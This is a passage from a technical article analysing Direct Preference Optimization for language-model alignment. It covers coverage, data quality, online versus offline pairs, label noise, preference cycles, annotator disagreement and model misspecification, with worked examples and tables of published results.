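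$$\eta\,\beta\,c\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) \cdot \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

where c is the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label.

If every response has its own logit, the product of the gradients is $\pi_\theta(y_l) - \pi_\theta(y_w)$ for every uncompared response z. The probabilities must sum to one, so those of all uncompared responses, good or bad, rise or fall by the same proportion. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same claim as Kim and colleagues, that an uncompared response keeps its probability, and that claim is wrong for the same reason. The error is small for long text because $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ are both tiny.

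Shared parameters matter much more in a language model. A response that was not compared becomes more likely if the parameter changes that raise its probability are more similar to those that raise the preferred response's probability than to those that raise the rejected response's.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model to show how this can help. The model has two parameters and describes each of three responses by two features: (0, 1) for A, (½, ½) for B and (1, 0) for C. A response's logit is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the corresponding parameter. Let the true rewards be 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third. The table shows the policy DPO reaches if judges compare only B with C, with enough Bradley-Terry labels to reveal the true reward gap between them.

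| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DPO, one logit for each response | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| DPO, shared features | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Optimum of J | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

With shared features, DPO finds the optimum even though no judge saw A. The probability of B falls, although judges prefer B to C, because training favours the direction from C to B in feature space and A lies further in that direction. But the data don't show whether A's reward follows this pattern. If A's true reward were −3, training would produce the same policy, and expected reward would fall from −0.67 to −1.75.

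### The coverage theorem

The argument that poor coverage separates DPO from RLHF comes from a theorem by Song and colleagues. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, and that the implicit reward has a small average squared error, ε, on that policy's responses. Let C be the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that any policy reaches on any response. If C is finite, then

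$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

If C is infinite, there is a policy that meets the same accuracy condition but has a J of minus infinity.

Their proof uses a reference policy that produces only two of three possible responses. If β = 0.1 and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both, the errors cancel in the reward gap, so the policy still predicts the judges' preferences perfectly. But each response has only $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, of its optimal probability. The remaining 63 per cent goes to the response that the reference never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

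RLHF needs a weaker condition. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the policy that RLHF produces has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference, so the ratio needs a bound only for policies within that distance. Developers can enforce this range by clipping the scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. RLHF also measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so it penalises drift towards strange text as soon as the policy produces that text.

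The theorem concerns what accuracy on the data can guarantee, and it doesn't show that DPO training finds the bad policy. A language model gives every response some probability, so C is technically finite, but it is far too large for the bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and C must be at least that large if the policy may put all its probability on any one of them. The bound for RLHF can be very loose too, because a limited KL divergence still permits an exponentially large ratio on individual responses, as Song and colleagues point out.

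They tested the mechanism by adding a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own unlabelled samples, to DPO on a fixed dataset. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. Both runs used the same labels, so part of DPO's disadvantage came from drift that the fixed pairs didn't control.

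### The quality of the preferred responses

Pan and colleagues studied which properties of a fixed dataset matter most. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they ranked five responses with a reward model, then built datasets from different combinations of those responses.

The starting model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7 per cent. DPO was then trained on pairs drawn from five ranked responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. When the best response was always preferred, the win rate rose to between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent, depending on which of the other four was rejected. When the worst response was always rejected, it ranged from 25.8 per cent with a low-ranked preferred response to 36.5 per cent with the best.

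Improving the preferred response also widens the reward gap, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses stayed fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, better preferred responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points.

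Their theory assumes that the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Under that assumption, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this is $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues therefore do not expect a trained model to be much better than the preferred responses in its data. Their conclusion holds in that special case, but the experiments with weak pairs below show that it does not hold in general.

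They also analyse a common arrangement in which the preferred responses are fixed, perhaps because people or a stronger model wrote them, while the rejected ones come from the current policy. When the implicit gaps are small, the DPO weight on every pair is close to one half, and the average direction is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim \pi_w}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)]\Big).$$

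The first average is the direction of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses. The second is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the policy gradient. At the next order of approximation, the rejected responses contribute a KL penalty, so DPO approximately minimises the SFT loss plus β/2 times the KL divergence from the reference.

In this arrangement, the true reward affects the step only through the choice of preferred responses. Because the trainer labels the fixed response as preferred in every pair, DPO moves the policy towards the source of those responses even if the policy's own responses are better. In Pan and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and further SFT on the same preferred responses scored 35.8 per cent. The two methods scored within a point of each other on each of the other four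 benchmarks.

Good responses can also make labels more informative. Kim and colleagues study this in a simple model where each response is a number, the reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution. They compare pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one response is the best of K. Suppose K is so large that the best sample lands on the target, and the policy's mean is δ standard deviations from it. By their formula, each label then gives (δ² + 1)/2 times as much information as a label on an ordinary pair, which is five times as much when δ is 3 but half as much when δ is 0. Choosing the best of many samples therefore helps most when the policy is far from good responses.

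Their language-model experiment, also with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples. The resulting model beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, and in 58.6 per cent after a second round with new samples. These results don't isolate the effect of quality, because the new responses were both higher-scoring and closer to the policy, and the second round added more training.

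### Learning from weak pairs

A model can also learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from two smaller models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They always labelled the response from the larger of the two as preferred, without using a judge. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

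| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 57.2 |
| The 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the preferred responses | 57.5 |
| DPO on the 3-billion over 1.5-billion pairs | 63.4 |
| DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The original data used responses from much stronger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Even pairs from models with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters raised the score to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored only 45.8. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only responses from weaker models. SFT on the preferred responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5.

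Pan and colleagues' formula explains how this can happen. Suppose that 80 per cent of the reference policy's responses are good, compared with 60 per cent of the preferred responses and 50 per cent of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred responses would pull the policy down towards 60 per cent. The odds that a response is good are 1.5 times as high among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, so at β = 1 DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by 1.5, which raises the share of good responses to 86 per cent. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, and the share exceeds 99 per cent. But weak preferred responses can help only when the rejected ones are weaker still. If the rejected responses came from the reference policy itself, the optimal policy's share of good responses at β = 1 would be 60 per cent, the same as for SFT.

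The pairs give the model a direction to move in but may not show how far to go. In a small test by Geng and colleagues, a model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. If readers liked about six headings, the labels would have been correct, but DPO would still have made the model much worse.

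Geng and colleagues also prove a result for logistic regression, where one teacher model supplies the preferred labels and another supplies the rejected ones. A teacher's quality is the cosine between its parameters and the true ones. If the first teacher is better than the second, the difference between their parameters points partly in the true direction, even if both are worse than the student they are training. The teachers' errors can still harm the student, but in high dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors, so training for the right length of time improves the student with high probability. The useful signal is proportional to $(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$, where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, so it shrinks as the student's parameters approach the true direction.

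Training on pairs with a clear difference in quality doesn't always improve the model. Across 21 combinations of models from one family, results improved with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The two datasets that made the model worse paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO may have lowered the probability of rejected responses that were much better than the model's own.

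Geng and colleagues also found that improving the preferred responses brings little further gain once they are as good as the responses of the model being trained. Pan and colleagues started from the same model and found large gains, but mostly on AlpacaEval 2, where scores also varied most across Geng and colleagues' weak datasets, from 15.8 to 36.1. The choice of benchmark may therefore account for much of the disagreement. The comparisons also differ in design, because Geng and colleagues kept only the best result for each source of preferred responses, while Pan and colleagues held the rejected response fixed.

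### Offline, semi-online and online training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline training, which uses fixed pairs, with online training, which uses pairs sampled during training. The experiments used small T5 models and IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Online training produced better policies at the same KL divergence on all four datasets. A preference model trained only on the offline pairs labelled the online pairs, so online training had no extra human labels.

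Better coverage could explain the advantage of online training, since it uses responses from many successive policies. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving all the online pairs, shuffling them and training a new model on them offline. Performance hardly improved over ordinary offline training, except on one dataset. The shuffled data covered the same responses, but at any given step most pairs came from a much earlier or later policy. Limited shuffling did not hurt performance, which suggests that pairs can be slightly out of date.

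High-quality responses didn't close the gap either. When Tang and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the final online policy, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Pan and colleagues improved only the preferred response, so their results don't necessarily contradict this. Tang and colleagues' pairs were more like the harmful ones in Geng and colleagues' study, where both responses were far better than the model could produce.

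Lanchantin and colleagues more recently tested DPO itself, along with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and on ordinary user requests, with a reward model scoring the responses. Offline DPO used pairs from the starting model throughout. Semi-online DPO updated the pair-generating model every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

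| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

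The offline pairs were on-policy when training began, so the gap shows how much performance DPO can lose just because its pairs become old. A delay of 100 steps did not measurably hurt performance in mathematics, but it made training on the chat task too unstable to use. The chat scores may also be somewhat unreliable, because the reward model favoured long answers and responses grew longer during training.

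Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and for the mathematics task the gradients explain why. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p. The gradient of p is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{incorrect}]\Big).$$

Lanchantin and colleagues formed each DPO pair from a random correct response and a random incorrect one. At the reference policy, the average DPO update is β/2 times the same bracket, so for any single problem it points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so there are no large reward gaps for the logistic function to compress. The two methods still weight problems differently. The policy gradient scales each problem by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy succeeds on half its attempts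 and 0.09 when it succeeds on nine in ten, while DPO gives both problems the same weight as long as each has a valid pair.

The match is exact only while the policy equals the reference. Updating the reference along with the generating model restores the match each time. Lanchantin and colleagues found that leaving the reference fixed increased the risk of answers becoming very short on the mathematics task. Since they ran GRPO only on fresh samples, the experiment doesn't show whether old samples would have harmed GRPO as much as they harmed DPO.

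Pairs of a model's own fresh responses aren't always better for training it if the model is weak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds. In each round they used either UltraFeedback responses or responses sampled from the model at the start of that round. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, rounded to the nearest per cent.

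| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 28 | 21 | 6 |
| Own responses | None | 34 | 14 | 4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 28 | 24 | 6 |
| UltraFeedback | Own responses | 41 | 33 | 5 |
| Own responses | UltraFeedback | 36 | 22 | 6 |
| Own responses | Own responses | 45 | 19 | 6 |

Llama-3, which had already had preference training, always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. Zephyr, which had only had SFT, did best when it started with UltraFeedback and then switched to its own responses. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback throughout, but its scores were so low that the differences mean little.

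Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse responses and later needs high-quality ones. A simpler explanation is coverage. If a policy rarely produces a good response, its own pairs mostly compare one poor response with another, while responses from other models can include better ones. A policy gradient has the same difficulty, because it also learns only from responses that the policy already produces.

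## Checking the preference labels

Even on well-chosen pairs, DPO's average step agrees with the gradient of J only if the share of judges who choose each response follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same reward that J averages. The shares may not follow that model even when every judge answers honestly.

### One-sided labels

A flexible model trained for long enough on single votes pushes the implicit reward gap of each pair towards infinity. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best-fitting policy then never produces the rejected response, whatever β is, so the KL penalty no longer restrains it. A few more votes per pair don't solve the problem, because they are often unanimous too. If 80 per cent of judges would choose A over B, three votes are unanimous 52 per cent of the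 time and five votes 33 per cent.

When every label on a pair favours A, the DPO coefficient is always positive, but the coefficient in the gradient of J turns negative once the implicit reward gap exceeds the true reward gap. From then on, each DPO step on the pair opposes the gradient of J. The table shows this for a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β set to 1. A has a true reward of 1.39 and B has 0, so 80 per cent of judges would choose A, but all the recorded votes are for A.

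| Implicit gap | Probability of A | Expected reward | J | DPO loss on the recorded votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |

The loss improves with each row, while J peaks in the second row and then falls back to its starting value. Expected reward keeps rising, but only because the votes happened to favour the better response. If the dataset contains many such prompts with one vote each, about a fifth of the votes will favour the worse response. A model that memorises every vote will always give the worse response on the prompts where the vote favoured it, so its average reward is 1.11 for any β. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximises J would average almost 1.39.

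Labelling each pair with a single vote does no harm if the model sees each vote only once, because the average gradient over fresh votes still has the right direction on every pair. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO for assuming deterministic labels when human judgements vary. The DPO loss does allow for varying votes, but a dataset with one vote per pair doesn't record the variation.

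Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses, A, B and C, and one vote on each pair. A beat B, and both beat C. After 18,000 updates, the DPO policy always chose A, for every β they tried. They also pointed out that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. In most language datasets, nearly every rejected response has lost its only comparison.

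A reward model that fits the same votes as closely as possible would also have infinite reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still works in the reinforcement learning stage. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model, though stopping training early can partly replace it.

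### A bounded target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward with a probability of winning. Let $W_\mu(y)$ be the probability that a judge prefers y to a response drawn from μ, the distribution that supplied the compared responses. IPO maximises the average of $W_\mu$ under the policy, minus the usual KL penalty, and its optimal policy is

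$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{W_\mu(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Since $W_\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, even if the judges are unanimous. The loss that leads to this policy is the squared difference between a labelled pair's implicit reward gap and ½. The table gives each method's target gap when the data contain a single pair.

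| Share of votes for the preferred response | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

The same β therefore restrains IPO more strongly. For near-ties, IPO needs a β about a quarter as large to reach a similar policy.

IPO's optimum is no longer the optimum of J, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Responses with rewards of 5 and 10 both win more than 99 per cent of comparisons with a response whose reward is 0, so IPO barely distinguishes them when they are compared with such alternatives. This is reasonable when there are too few labels to measure large gaps anyway, but it is a drawback when the data contain reliable information about how much better one response is.

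### Preferences that no reward explains

Collecting more votes can't help if no reward function could produce the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a consistency condition. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference equal a difference in reward, so log-odds must add across comparisons. If A beats B with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2, which is a preference of 88 per cent. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violates the condition. The condition can also fail without a cycle, as it would in the example above if A beat C only 73 per cent of the time.

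In such cases there is no true reward whose average DPO could raise, but DPO still has an optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives the condition that characterises it. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that judges prefer response i to response j, and the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the implicit rewards r at the optimum satisfy

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) \quad \text{for every response } i.$$

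The left side is the response's actual win rate against the sampler μ, and the right side is the win rate that the policy predicts. The right side rises with the implicit reward $r_i$, so DPO ranks responses by their actual win rate. IPO also ranks them this way.

For example, suppose judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 90 per cent. A wins a majority against both B and C, but B beats C by a larger margin than A does. The table gives DPO's solution for three samplers, with C's implicit reward set to zero for comparison.

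| Shares of A, B and C in the sampler | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| One third each | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.77 |

When C is common, B moves ahead of A because it beats C. Even unlimited labels wouldn't change this. The example also helps explain the earlier result that the DPO solution is independent of the sampler only under Bradley-Terry. If a sampler draws almost only A and B, the policy has to fit the preference between them exactly, and the same is true for every other pair. A policy that is optimal for all samplers must therefore fit every pair exactly, which is possible only if a single reward function explains all the preferences.

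*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also proves that no single sampler makes IPO rank a response that beats all others first for every set of preferences, although for any given set some sampler does. The result also holds for DPO, because the two methods share a ranking rule. This shared rule casts doubt on an example by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO and IPO chose different winners among four responses, with a uniform reference policy. If all pairs were equally common, both optima would favour the response with the highest win rate, so the reported difference probably came from how the pairs were sampled or from unfinished training.

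Switching to a reward model and reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy on the same pairs, even when Bradley-Terry fails, provided that a finite best-fitting reward exists. The reward model depends on the sampler in the same way as DPO does, and the policy gradient then maximises that model's scores.

A larger model doesn't avoid it either. Wills and colleagues measure the violation with the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, which sums the log-odds around a triangle of three responses, squares the sum and averages over random triangles. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. For a model flexible enough to represent the best-fitting scores, the lowest DPO loss exceeds the unavoidable loss from random votes by at most $\mathcal{I}/24$. If all true and predicted preferences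 lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. In the example above with equal shares, $\mathcal{I}$ is 1.07, which gives a lower bound of about 0.002 and an upper bound of about 0.045. The actual excess is 0.032, small enough to miss in a training curve even though the winner changes.

### Repeated rounds of training

The consequences can accumulate when each trained policy generates the pairs for the next round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this process, assuming that each round reaches the DPO optimum. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the rest come from a fixed distribution. The reference policy is also a mixture, proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$.

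If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a, and the fixed distributions are uniform, the policy circles around the uniform distribution without settling on it whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2} > 1.$$

With β = 0.1, a fixed reference (α = 0) and only on-policy pairs (λ = 1), majorities of 54.4 per cent are enough to cause instability. More off-policy pairs or a larger β can restore stability, unless the reference fully follows the policy (α = 1).

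The same paper proves that for preferences with a strong consistent ranking, a fully updated reference makes the policy collapse onto the top response. Where Bradley-Terry holds, this happens without any fault in the labels, because the optimum doesn't depend on the sampler and each round therefore multiplies a response's probability by the same reward factor. If α is below 1, the policy converges to the one that maximises J with β(1 − α) in place of β, so α = 0.9 makes the KL penalty effectively ten times weaker. If α is 1, the penalty keeps shrinking every round. Updating the reference can keep DPO steps close to the policy gradient, as in the online experiments described earlier, but it also steadily weakens the penalty that limits how far the policy follows mistaken labels.

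In simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on five qualities, 118 of 7,497 sets of four responses contained a preference cycle. For each pair, the simulation picked one quality at random and turned the difference in ratings into a preference. A could beat B on correctness, B could beat C on coherence, and C could beat A on verbosity. Because such cycles can arise without anyone holding cyclic preferences, the count doesn't estimate how often people have them. The simulations also updated small tables of probabilities, not language models.

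### Annotators who disagree

Each judge may follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while the pooled labels mislead. Suppose that 70 per cent of judges have a reward gap of +1 for A over B, and the other 30 per cent have a gap of −4. The average gap is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so B has the higher average reward. But the pooled preference for A is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517.$$

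If J averages the judges' rewards, its gradient at the reference policy has a coefficient of −0.5 on this pair, while DPO's has +0.017. DPO therefore moves in the wrong direction from the first step, even with on-policy pairs and unlimited labels. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, it ends up giving A a probability of 0.67, whereas the policy that maximises J gives A less than 0.01.

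This happens because the logistic function turns the minority's gap of −4 into a preference 0.48 below an even split, and the majority's gap of 1 into one 0.23 above it, so a fourfold difference in strength shrinks to about twofold. If all the gaps were ten times smaller, the function would be nearly linear over their range, the pooled preference would favour B, and DPO would start in the right direction. With the original gaps, a reward model fitted to the pooled labels would also score A higher, by 0.07, and reinforcement learning would then raise A's probability.

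One can object to using average reward as the standard, because averaging gaps across people assumes that the consistency of their choices measures how much they care. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −4 means only that a person chooses B 98 per cent of the time, which could reflect a strong preference or just careful reading. Someone who rejects that assumption might prefer to satisfy the majority, which DPO roughly does here. But defending DPO this way means giving up the claim that it raises average reward.

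In social choice theory, the study of voting rules, a response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. By the win-rate condition above, DPO instead ranks responses by this score whenever the pairs are independent draws. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that RLHF without a KL limit is equivalent to choosing the response with the highest Borda score, and that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in the paper's setting.

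They then ask how much this can reduce average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with scale b, so a utility difference of 1 corresponds to a reward gap of b. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy. The table gives their results for large b and unlimited data.

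| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about b/2 | At least about b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about b, at most of order b² | At least exponential in b |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About b/2 | About b/2 |

For RLHF and DPO with a KL limit, even a bound that depends on b no longer holds if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that does as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy within the same KL limit, without fitting a reward.

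These are worst cases, and the example with two groups is milder. On this scale, b = 4 would give the majority utilities of 0.25 for A and 0 for B, and the minority 0 for A and 1 for B. The average utility is 0.175 for A and 0.30 for B, so B's is 1.7 times as high. Nash learning would also choose A, because A wins 51.7 per cent of comparisons. Nash learning has a better guarantee over all populations, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better policy for each one.

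No method could be guaranteed to get the example right from one anonymous vote per judge, because a population in which everyone has a gap of +0.07 would produce the same votes, and in that population A is better. Gölz and colleagues use a similar argument to prove their lower bound for all methods. The bound no longer applies to all methods when each user makes several comparisons, but it still holds for RLHF and Nash learning, which ignore who made each comparison.

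### Checks on a sample of labels

Collecting a second vote on a random sample of the training pairs, from a different judge each time, directly tests for one-sided labels. If the trained policy predicts the recorded votes with 99 per cent confidence but the second votes match them only 70 per cent of the time, the policy has memorised votes and has probably passed the peak of J on many pairs.

The second votes also show how much information the labels contain. If p is the probability that a judge prefers the first response, two independent votes agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If p were 0.8 on every pair, the votes would agree 68 per cent of the time, while 50 per cent agreement means that they are no better than coin flips. Near-ties contribute little to the average DPO direction, so the labelling budget may be better spent elsewhere. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role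 of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts by how much the preference probabilities vary between pairs of responses. On UltraFeedback, training on the top 10 per cent of prompts worked better than training on all of them. They also prove that low variance implies a small DPO gradient. However, their theorem uses the policy's own predicted preferences, which are all one half at the reference policy, so taken literally it implies that the first step is zero. A similar bound does hold at that point if the judges' preferences are used instead.

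To separate disagreement from noise, a developer needs to record who made each judgement and ask some people the same question twice. The repeats should be well spaced, because people may remember their earlier answers. In the example with two groups, a judge who sees the pair again gives the same answer 71 per cent of the time, while two different judges agree 50 per cent of the time. If all judges had the same gap of +0.07, both figures would be 50 per cent. When the two rates differ, the developer can estimate the gap for each judge or group, average these gaps, and look for pairs where the average has the opposite sign to the pooled preference.

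Cycles are harder to test for, because single votes create many false ones. If three responses are equally good, one vote on each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Even with true gaps of 1, 1 and 2, which follow Bradley-Terry exactly, 13 per cent of such triangles look cyclic. A useful test therefore needs many votes on all three pairs. In the earlier example, where A beats both rivals but B beats C by more, the log-odds sum to 2.2 around the triangle. The standard error of that sum is about 0.4 with 100 votes per pair, so the violation is clear, but about 1 with 20 votes per pair. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of the triangle-curl to future work. Squaring the measured sums would overstate the triangle-curl, because sampling noise adds to the square.

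A less demanding check uses the result about samplers. The developer fits the same kind of reward model separately to two sets of pairs from different samplers, then compares the reward gaps the two models predict on a third set. If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the predictions should agree apart from sampling noise, so a systematic difference suggests that no single reward explains the labels. It could also mean that the reward model is too restricted to fit both sets at once.

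## Checking what the model can represent

Even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO can end with a lower expected reward than it started with. This can happen because the probabilities of a language model's responses depend on the same parameters, so training can't set each probability separately.

### When the optimal policy is out of reach

The DPO derivation starts from $\pi^*$, the best of all possible distributions over responses. A policy that can represent every such distribution is called tabular, because it is equivalent to a table with one adjustable entry for each response. Language models are far from tabular, since even a model with 8 billion parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

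If some parameter setting produces $\pi^*$, sharing does no harm, because that setting both maximises J and minimises the DPO loss. Otherwise, each method finds the policy closest to $\pi^*$ that the model can produce. J and the DPO loss measure closeness differently, so the two methods can reach different policies.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the DPO solution as a projection. Each parameter setting has an implicit reward, and together these form the set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that the policy can express. If judges compare each pair $n(y_1, y_2)$ times, DPO finds

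$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y_1, y_2} n(y_1, y_2)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(\Delta^*) \,\|\, \sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big).$$

When the true reward is in the set, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which pairs the model fits better. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to curved data depends on where the data points lie.

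### A model with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more probable and B, the best response, less probable.

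The table shows how each pair pushes θ at the start of training. The third column is the change in the pair's log-ratio when θ rises by one unit. The gradient of J multiplies this change by the true reward gap, and the DPO gradient multiplies it by $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ (with β = 1).

| Pair | True reward gap | Change in log-ratio | Term for J | Term for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 | 2 | −2 | −0.462 |
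| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 |
| B and C | 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.381 |
| Sum | | | −3 | −0.612 |

The gradient of J is one ninth of its sum, or −1/3, so a policy gradient step lowers θ. Only the comparison of A with C favours raising θ. Judges correctly prefer A to C, but the model cannot raise A relative to C without also lowering B.

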